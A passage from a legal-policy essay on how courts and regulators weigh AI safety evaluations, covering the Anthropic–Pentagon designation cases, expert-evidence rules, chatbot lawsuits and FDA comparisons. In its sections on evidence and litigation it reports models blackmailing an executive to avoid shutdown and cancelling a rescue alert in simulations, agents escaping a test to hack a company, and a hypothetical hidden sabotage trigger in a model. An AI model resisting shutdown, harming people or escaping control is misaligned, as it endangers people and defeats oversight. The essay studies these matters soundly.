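Neither provision establishes that a foreigner who uses Fable receives an export. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as sending it to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone using Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Letting a foreign employee open the weights would probably count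 as a release, according to the Harvard Law Review.

The department's best reply is that users can copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes use the version of a program that a computer runs to reconstruct the source code that people wrote, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country don't cover the version the computer runs. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should matter for Fable if it doesn't matter for ordinary software.

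Even if the department won that argument, it would be defending the order by citing a danger that Amazon had not reported. Amazon's finding concerned getting dangerous help from the model, not copying the model through distillation. A judge who accepted the distillation theory would therefore not be deferring to Amazon's finding.

### Could a court have reviewed the order?

Anthropic would have had trouble raising these doubts in an ordinary court challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts actions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's judicial review provisions. A judge therefore couldn't apply *State Farm* and ask whether the Commerce Department had considered that other models shared the weakness, or whether its explanation fitted the evidence.

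Courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials acted entirely outside their powers. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the D.C. Circuit heard the second kind of claim under an earlier export law with a similar exemption. But the Supreme Court warned in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that such claims rarely succeed. Showing that the agency misread its statute isn't enough, so the argument that using a model is not an export could fail even if it is right.

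A company called Legion Legaltech sued anyway, on 23 June, in the federal district court in Washington. It argued that cloud access to a model is not a release, and that the models and their output are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some kinds of trade restriction. The government lifted the order a week later. Federal courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists, unless the government seems likely to repeat it. No decision in *Legion Legaltech v. United States* appears to have been reported.

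The exemption protects an agency more than *Baltimore Gas* does, because under *Baltimore Gas* a judge at least reads the agency's reasons. An agency with weak evidence about a model has good reason to use export law, under which it may never have to produce that evidence. That the order lasted 18 days is therefore not evidence that a court would have accepted it.

### A designation based on distrust

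The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over what Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was fit to do. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed.

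Anthropic said it refused because, from training and testing Claude, it did not think the model was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. This was a developer's finding about its own model, and it went against the developer's commercial interest. Anthropic's objection to surveillance rested partly on a different argument, that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is an opinion about what the law should be, and a developer has no special claim to deference on that question.

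At a meeting on 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal supply-chain risk designation on 3 March, under two statutes.

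The Pentagon gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He said the risk had grown, citing the company's insistence on its terms, its questions about how the military had used Claude, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". All of this concerned whether the Pentagon could trust the company, and none of it came from a test of Claude. The government later conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

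### The refusal of a stay in April

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts because they were made under different statutes. Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked one on 26 March. Anthropic challenged the other directly in the D.C. Circuit, which refused on 8 April to suspend it while the case was pending. The court contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

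The judges had not yet decided whether the Pentagon had good grounds for the designation, although news reports sometimes presented the ruling as a defeat for Anthropic on the substance. A court deciding whether to suspend an order asks partly who would suffer more during the wait, and here the judges deferred to the Pentagon on the danger of interfering too soon. They also wrote that Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges" and would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, and they sped up the case.

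### Why Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon

On 27 August, with the record complete, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government had argued that she should defer as much as possible because the designation was a prediction within the Pentagon's expertise. Lin answered that "even according maximum deference" she could find no basis for it. The statute in her case, section 3252 of Title 10, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read this as covering covert acts, and the Pentagon had given no concrete reason to expect any from Anthropic. The company had stated its restrictions openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

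She also found that the reasons came after the decision. Hegseth publicly ordered the designation on Friday 27 February, Michael's memo was dated the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the papers on Tuesday. Every document supporting the designation dated from those few days or from the lawsuit, except a contractor's background report that contained no evidence of the alleged risks. Earlier records from the government's years of work with Anthropic contained no supply-chain concerns. An agency may start with a preference, but Lin thought one working day was too short for a real assessment.

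The risk assessment also came from the wrong official. Pentagon regulations require one from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael made it instead. He said that his office had taken over this work for AI after a reorganisation, though nobody had amended the regulations. Michael was negotiating the disputed contract, so he had more at stake than the under secretary for intelligence would have had.

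The government's explanation then changed. In a statement to the court on 17 March, Michael said Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version first. A week later, Michael discussed only the risk from future updates. The government's final position was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a new version before delivering it.

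The statute also required Hegseth to decide that no milder measure would work and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees, but they did not discuss any alternatives. The obvious one was to stop buying Claude, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to do so.

Other evidence convinced Lin that the stated reasons were not the real ones. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to the military. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed the company that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. In April officials were discussing how to use Mythos in government. Lin relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. She concluded that the government had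 violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

If the government had given Anthropic a chance to respond, the company could have explained in an afternoon that it had no access to installed models, which might have prevented the main factual mistake. Similarly, a developer who sees an evaluator's finding in draft can point out a misconfigured test before an agency relies on it.

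### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the conclusion that continued use of Claude was a national security risk, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

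Much of the difference comes from the statutes. The D.C. Circuit applied section 4713 of Title 41, which refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, regardless of the company's motive.

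| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive | Needed | Not needed |
| Evidence of risk | No sign that Anthropic would commit sabotage | Trained-in restrictions had already blocked some government tasks |
| Reason for the exclusion | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of an essential contract term |
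| Chance to respond | Needed before the designation | Prompt notice and a later chance to contest it were enough |
| Result | Designation cancelled | Designation upheld |

The judges also interpreted similar facts differently. Katsas relied on occasions when Claude had refused tasks for government users. These probably include a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Lin had discounted because the agency used the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Katsas also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. Since Anthropic could enforce its terms through training, he wrote, the Pentagon reasonably feared that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter installed models, but the court found it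 enough that the company trained Claude and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Henderson thought Congress meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary over Congress's account of the threats it had in mind. Both objections are about what the statute means, which courts decide for themselves after *Loper Bright*, so deference on the facts would not save the designation if the majority misread "manipulate".

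The majority's reading could also put developers in an awkward position. In June the government acted against Fable because its safeguards were reportedly too easy to get round. Under the September ruling, training a model to refuse requests can count as manipulating it. The two positions are compatible, since a safeguard that protects the public from criminals may hinder a soldier. But a developer that sells the same model to the public and the military would have to know whether the government regards each kind of refusal as protection or as a threat.

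### The case for deferring to the Pentagon

The government told the D.C. Circuit that deference is "at its apex" for predictions about national security, according to Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*. The general argument is a good one, because judges know little about military operations, some of the evidence may be secret, and soldiers could die if a court is wrong. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court gave weight to the executive's view that even training terrorist groups in peaceful negotiation could help them commit violence. But the justices added that national security concerns do not justify "abdication of the judicial role", which Lin quoted.

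The Pentagon's strongest factual argument was that its own tests might not catch a restriction hidden in a new version of Claude. Null findings are weak evidence, which supports this argument. If Anthropic trained a model to fail only in some rare battlefield situation, testers would miss the failure unless they happened to try that situation. Lin rejected the argument mainly because the government had offered no evidence that its testing was inadequate. A blind trial, in which testers examined a model with a similar restriction deliberately hidden in it, could have supplied some.

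Such an experiment would have shown a weakness in the testing of every supplier's models, though, so the Pentagon still needed its argument about trust to justify singling out Anthropic. A buyer can reasonably care whether it trusts a supplier, especially when it can't inspect the product fully. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a company supplying a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. This seems a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it is a much weaker reason to tell contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including non-military work. The government conceded that it had no statutory basis for that part of Hegseth's announcement.

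*Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* (Tuli, 2026) argues that courts must separate genuine security judgements from pretextual ones. Lin's approach shows how a judge can do this without second-guessing military experts. She compared dates, read the regulations and noticed that officials were behaving as though they didn't believe their own warning, all without needing to know how likely sabotage was. A judge could make the same checks on an agency that claimed to rely on an evaluation. If the agency announced a ban on Friday and commissioned the test the following Monday, the judge would have good reason to doubt that the test had influenced the decision, however well the evaluators had run it.

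Neither ruling settles how a court would treat a well-documented test. A proper evaluation process would usually prevent most of the faults Lin found, so an agency that tests first and writes down its reasons has little to fear from her decision. The D.C. Circuit's decision raises a different problem. If a court will uphold a security prediction based on past disputes and a supplier's theoretical ability to cause trouble, an agency that can use a national security statute has less reason to test a model at all.

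The outcomes of both cases could still change. The government appealed Lin's temporary order to the Ninth Circuit, but the parties agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and the Ninth Circuit does not appear to have decided anything since. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Until it does, the designation under section 4713 remains in force, and contractors have to keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon.

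## What weight do findings carry in lawsuits against developers?

Someone harmed by an AI model can sue the developer without waiting for an agency to act. The court then has no agency decision to review, so the deference that courts owe agencies doesn't apply. The judge decides whether an evaluator may testify, and the jury, or the judge if there is no jury, decides how much weight to give the testimony. A finding the judge admits is only advisory, because jurors can reject it without giving reasons.

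### Getting past the judge

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal courts. The side that calls an expert must show that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that the testimony rests on enough facts or data, that it comes from reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. An amendment in December 2023 spelled out that the judge must find each of these more likely than not. Its drafters thought too many judges had been letting juries decide whether experts had enough data and had applied their methods reliably.

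The preponderance standard applies here too, but to the evaluator's method rather than the danger. A judge can suspect that an evaluator's conclusion is wrong and still admit it because the method is sound. She can also admit testimony from two evaluators who contradict each other, which leaves the jury with Brewer's problem of choosing between experts whose reasoning it can't follow.

The Supreme Court set out how judges should assess the reliability of scientific evidence in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. Until then, many courts had admitted such evidence only if the field generally accepted the method. The Court made general acceptance one factor among several, along with whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its error rate,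 and the standards that control its use.

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice given massive doses. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. It also held that appeals courts may overturn rulings on expert testimony only for an abuse of discretion, so two trial judges could treat the same AI evaluator differently and both be upheld.

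Under *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), judges must also check the reliability of testimony from experts who rely on experience. The expert in that case was a tyre analyst who had inspected a blown tyre by sight and touch. A tester who has bypassed the safeguards on dozens of models and thinks a new model's safeguards are weak would have to explain how that experience supports the conclusion.

### The *Daubert* factors applied to a study of AI models

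Four non-profits that sued in November 2026 to halt frontier AI development cite a 2025 Anthropic study. According to Sostav's *Правозащитники потребовали через суд остановить разработку продвинутого ИИ*, most of the models in the study's simulations would act in ways that could kill a person. The study is apparently *Agentic Misalignment*, which put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, a model could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. In another, the executive was stuck in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help.

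The study does fairly well on testability. Anthropic released the code, so a developer's expert could rerun the scenarios and show if the results don't replicate. But nobody can safely test the claim a plaintiff would most like to make, that a model would cancel a real emergency alert.

Anthropic published the study itself without going through a journal first. That counts against the study a little, though the *Daubert* Court did not make peer review essential. The usual worry that a company's research will favor its own products is weaker here, because the results were bad for Anthropic's models.

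The error rate is harder to judge. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 90 to 98 per cent, but that interval covers only chance variation between runs of one scenario. When the researchers told the model to consider first whether it was in a test, it resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the model concludes that it is in a test, and no one knows the rate in real use. Evaluators also have no agreed standards for building such scenarios, and the researchers deliberately left the models few harmless ways to reach their goals.

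General acceptance is probably the study's weakest point. Many alignment researchers use simulations like these, but they disagree about what the results mean. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues at AISI, compares research on AI scheming to early attempts to teach apes language, and criticises the scheming research for relying on anecdotes and lacking proper controls.

A federal judge would probably let an evaluator testify about what the models did in these simulations, but not that the models are likely to kill people in real use. That prediction has the kind of gap between data and conclusion that led to the exclusion of the plaintiff's experts in General Electric v. Joiner.

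The main lawsuits against AI developers are in state courts, where Rule 702 doesn't apply. Florida follows *Daubert*. California judges exclude speculative opinions under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), and they still require new scientific techniques to be generally accepted in their field. An evaluator whose methods are disputed may therefore have more trouble testifying in San Francisco, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters, than in Miami.

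### What the developer knew

A finding can matter in a lawsuit even if its method is too weak for an expert to defend. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Whether the care was reasonable depends on what the developer knew or should have known. If an evaluator warned a company in March that its model helped novices attack hospitals, and the company released it unchanged in April, the warning is evidence of what the company knew, even if the test was flawed. Courts also generally let one side use the other's statements against it, so a developer's internal test report may reach the jury without expert testimony.

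In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Ford knew from its own crash tests that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, and it had decided against inexpensive fixes.

A finding can also change which precautions a developer should have taken. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In the earlier example, a positive finding raised the probability that a model was dangerous from 2 to 14 per cent. If a dangerous model would do $100 million of damage, the expected loss rises from $2 million to $14 million. Under Hand's rule, a developer could skip a $5 million safeguard that would prevent the damage before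 the finding, but would be negligent to skip it afterwards. A null finding helps the developer because it lowers the expected loss to about $450,000, and the rule does not require safeguards that cost more than that.

A developer can't avoid liability just by showing that its rivals test as little as it does. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios and missed the weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner responsible because a whole industry may lag behind in adopting "new and available devices". Common practice is still evidence of what is reasonable, though, and a jury may well be reluctant to fault a developer for skipping a test that no competent evaluator had yet invented.

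### The chatbot deaths

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged in their complaint that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The *First Amended Complaint* describes his decline as a pattern that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped".

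These records come from monitoring one user, not from a structured test of the model. If the allegations are right, the records are better evidence than an evaluation would be of what OpenAI could have known about Adam. An evaluation might have shown that the model sometimes handled such conversations badly, but not that Adam was in danger. OpenAI can reply that no employee saw the flags, and the family would then have to argue that someone should have. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that more than a million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT that showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, so a single flag would not have made Adam stand out, though 200 might have.

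The family also relies on the allegation that OpenAI cut its tests short. The complaint says Sam Altman brought forward GPT-4o's launch to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that the company did a week of testing instead of months. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a later complaint against the company, also alleges that the testing took a week.

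To win on this point, a family has to show that longer testing would probably have revealed the problem and led OpenAI to fix it. The first part is easier to show because OpenAI acknowledged, when the Raines sued, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A test that simulated weeks of use might have found this before launch. However, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

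A California judge grouped *Raine* with 11 other cases in February 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), so one ruling on whether an expert may testify could affect all 12. More families have sued since, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the litigation was continuing in December.

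### The suit to freeze frontier development

The non-profits that cite Anthropic's simulations are trying to prevent a harm that has mostly not happened yet. Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current one (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

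The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop business practices that break other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. They cite a California law that stops developers from arguing in their defense that an AI acted autonomously.

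Evaluations are a small part of the reported evidence. The complaint relies more on incidents, such as the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, and on statements by the companies and their staff. It quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official who described the risks as worse than a nuclear meltdown, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*.

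Amodei's estimate would probably fail the *Daubert* test if he offered it as an expert, because it didn't come from a method with a known error rate. The plaintiffs can still use it as the company's own statement, but it is better evidence of what Amodei believed than of the actual risk. The complaint also quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". In Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a man who sued OpenAI in Hawaii quotes the same remark and concedes that Altman was probably joking. The incidents are better evidence because they happened outside a simulation, though hacking a company still falls far short of a catastrophe.

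The plaintiffs must first show that they can sue. Under this California law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can qualify by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The non-profits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with AI's harms, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

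If the non-profits ask for an order before trial, a California judge will weigh how likely they are to win against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. Judges rarely grant such an order if money could compensate for the harm later. A federal judge refused for that reason in March 2025 to stop Anthropic from training on song lyrics, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers file amended lyrics lawsuit against Anthropic*. The non-profits have a good answer, which is that money can't compensate people for a catastrophe that kills them. They also cite a securities filing in which Anthropic warned, Athrappully reports, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

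Plaintiffs will find it harder to show that they are likely to win. No California statute forbids building a more capable model. SB 53 regulates frontier developers but doesn't forbid it, which suggests that the legislature chose disclosure over a ban. California judges can also decline to grant an order under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to decide complex policy questions that belong to legislators or agencies. An order against five companies would leave their other competitors free to continue, which reduces the harm it could prevent.

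Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny found that none had filed a response by 13 November. In the Hawaii case, OpenAI argued that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, and the defendants may well make a similar argument in this suit.

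If the plaintiffs won, the court would have to rely on evaluators more than the complaint does. Someone would have to decide whether a new model was "more capable" than the last one, which could be unclear if it was better at programming but no better at biology. The court's order would make that finding binding without the definitions and thresholds that a statute could provide.

Florida's attorney general asked a state judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent third-party safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The motion relies heavily on statements by OpenAI's own people, including new board member Paul Christiano, who sees "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the near term. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar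 OpenAI from developing new AI* doubts that an order under the Florida statute would have any force outside the state. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

### Should passing an evaluation protect a developer?

Developers may reasonably want a good finding to protect them in court if a bad one can help a plaintiff. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025, would have offered such protection through voluntary certification. The attorney general would have licensed private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models and applications. If someone later sued over an injury or property damage, the certificate would have helped the developer's defence.

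The strength of the bill's legal protection for developers varied between drafts. An affirmative defence would have defeated the claim even if the developer had been careless. A rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care would have left the plaintiff free to prove otherwise. The presumption would have changed less than it might appear, because plaintiffs in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness. The bill did not pass in 2025, and no version of the protection appears to have become law since.

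Supporters of this kind of protection argue that juries are badly placed to judge AI safety and may reach conflicting verdicts about the same model in different states. They argue that specialist certifiers could apply one standard and update it faster than a legislature could. Developers, who can now refuse outside testing, would also have a reason to invite it.

The main objection to a full defence for certified developers is that lawsuits tend to involve the models that certifiers got wrong. In the worked example, the test cleared 886 of 1,000 models, and four of those were dangerous. Those four would probably do much of the serious harm, and a full defence would leave their victims without compensation. A developer could also look for a lenient certifier, as factories in Gujarat did, and the attorney general's power under SB 813 to revoke a certifier's licence might have done little to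 prevent this.

The effect on testing is less clear. At present a developer that looks for problems creates evidence against itself, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to test less or write less down. Ignorance isn't a reliable defence, though, partly because of cases like *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), in which a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and required them to test their products. A certificate would give developers a reason to run whatever tests the certifier requires, but if it were a full defence, they would gain little by going further. If the certifier tested only for biological and cyber misuse, staff who suspected that a chatbot was harming lonely teenagers would have less reason to find out.

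A certificate should count as evidence of reasonable care, but only for the version the certifier tested and the dangers it tested for. A developer that withheld a bad result should lose that benefit. Federal approval gives makers of some medical devices much broader protection from lawsuits, but that approval follows a government review rather than a private one.

Legislators could encourage testing more directly by protecting developers that act on bad results. Federal courts already stop plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from using a finding of risk to seek punitive damages if the developer reported it promptly and fixed the problem before release. Victims could still claim compensation, and a developer that concealed the finding would get no protection.

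## What does the approval of drugs and medical devices show?

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the company has to prove that the drug is safe and effective. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. The company designs, pays for and runs the trials, often after discussing its plans with the FDA, which seldom tests drugs itself. The FDA's scientists then reanalyse the data and inspect some of the trial sites.

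The company needs "substantial evidence" that its drug works. Drug law defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, which is stricter than the fairly lenient test courts apply to agencies' findings under the same name. In a well-controlled trial, researchers usually assign patients at random to take the drug or go without it, and compare the results. The FDA then decides whether the benefits justify the risks.

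For decades the FDA generally wanted two such trials, in case the first result was a fluke. According to Mondaq's *FDA Announces A Single Pivotal Trial As The New Default Standard*, a drug with no effect has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing one trial by luck, and about a 0.06 per cent chance of passing two (0.025 × 0.025). In February 2026 the agency's leaders announced that one trial, plus confirmatory evidence such as animal studies, would normally be enough. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports that 66 per cent of the new drugs approved in 2024 already relied on a single trial, so the change was smaller than it sounds.

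The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and his colleague Vinay Prasad argued that two badly designed trials can give false assurance, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*. They have a point, because the calculation assumes that the trials' errors are unrelated, as it would for two evaluations of an AI model. But even a perfectly designed trial can produce a favorable result by chance, and a second trial is the obvious way to check whether it did.

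The legal standard also leaves the agency a lot of discretion. That same month, the FDA refused to review Moderna's application for a flu vaccine because it lacked an "adequate and well-controlled" study. The agency objected to the vaccine Moderna had used for comparison. A week later it agreed to review the application if Moderna did a further study in older adults after approval. A law that required "adequate" evaluations of AI models would give its regulator similar discretion to reverse its decisions.

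### Committees that only advise

Before making a decision, the FDA can consult a committee of outside experts, who usually vote in public on questions the agency has written. The votes are advisory. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 votes between 2010 and 2021 with what the agency did, and found that it followed 88 per cent of the votes. The figures for new drugs vary with the period studied.

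| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA in agreement a year later | FDA in agreement by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

By the end of the study, the FDA had approved a third of the drugs that a committee had voted against. Many of these approvals came years after the vote, when companies may have had better evidence, so the agency was not necessarily overruling its advisers. But it rarely asked them to look at the new evidence.

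The high rate of agreement doesn't show how much influence the committees have. As Daval and colleagues point out, the experts may persuade the agency or merely predict its decision, or the agency may organise a committee to favour the decision it wants. The agency also decides whether to consult a committee at all. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and an earlier study they cite found that the share of new drugs sent to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6 per cent in 2021. An AI regulator that could choose when to ask for an outside evaluation could nearly always follow evaluators' advice and still avoid hearing from them about its most doubtful decisions.

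The best-known disagreement concerned Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed likely to fail, then reanalysed the data and found a benefit at the high dose in one of them. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether that trial could be the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

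The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway in June 2021, but on different grounds. It used accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The drug reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency decided this was enough while Biogen ran another trial. Officials had told the committee they were not using amyloid as a surrogate endpoint. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later worked on the study of committee votes. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

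The FDA was entitled to disagree with its advisers, and it published its reasons, so a rule requiring it to answer their findings would probably not have changed the result. The agency's larger fault was changing the question after the advisers had answered it. If an AI regulator's evaluators report that a model can attack defended networks, and the regulator then decides to approve the model because of a new safeguard, it should first ask the evaluators to test that safeguard.

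### When a review blocks a lawsuit

Approval of a medical device can also prevent injured patients from suing. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery, and he and his wife sued the manufacturer under New York law. Congress had barred states from imposing device safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that this restriction ruled out most claims about the safety of a device with full FDA approval. Patients can still sue a manufacturer for breaking the FDA's rules.

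The FDA's review of an application for full approval takes an average of 1,200 hours. Most devices go through an easier process called clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. When the Supreme Court considered clearance in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a clearance review took an average of 20 hours. Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, and the Court let her sue the manufacturer. The FDA had told the manufacturer that clearance was not an endorsement of the device's safety.

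Drugs must pass a demanding review, but approval doesn't generally block claims that a manufacturer failed to warn of a danger. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a clinician injected the nausea drug Phenergan directly into Diana Levine's vein. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The FDA had approved the label, which did not specifically warn against this method of injection. The Supreme Court upheld the jury's verdict for Levine, partly because manufacturers can strengthen a warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. Makers of generic drugs can't do this, so they have more protection from such claims.

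| Case | What the agency had done | Could the victim sue? |
|---|---|---|
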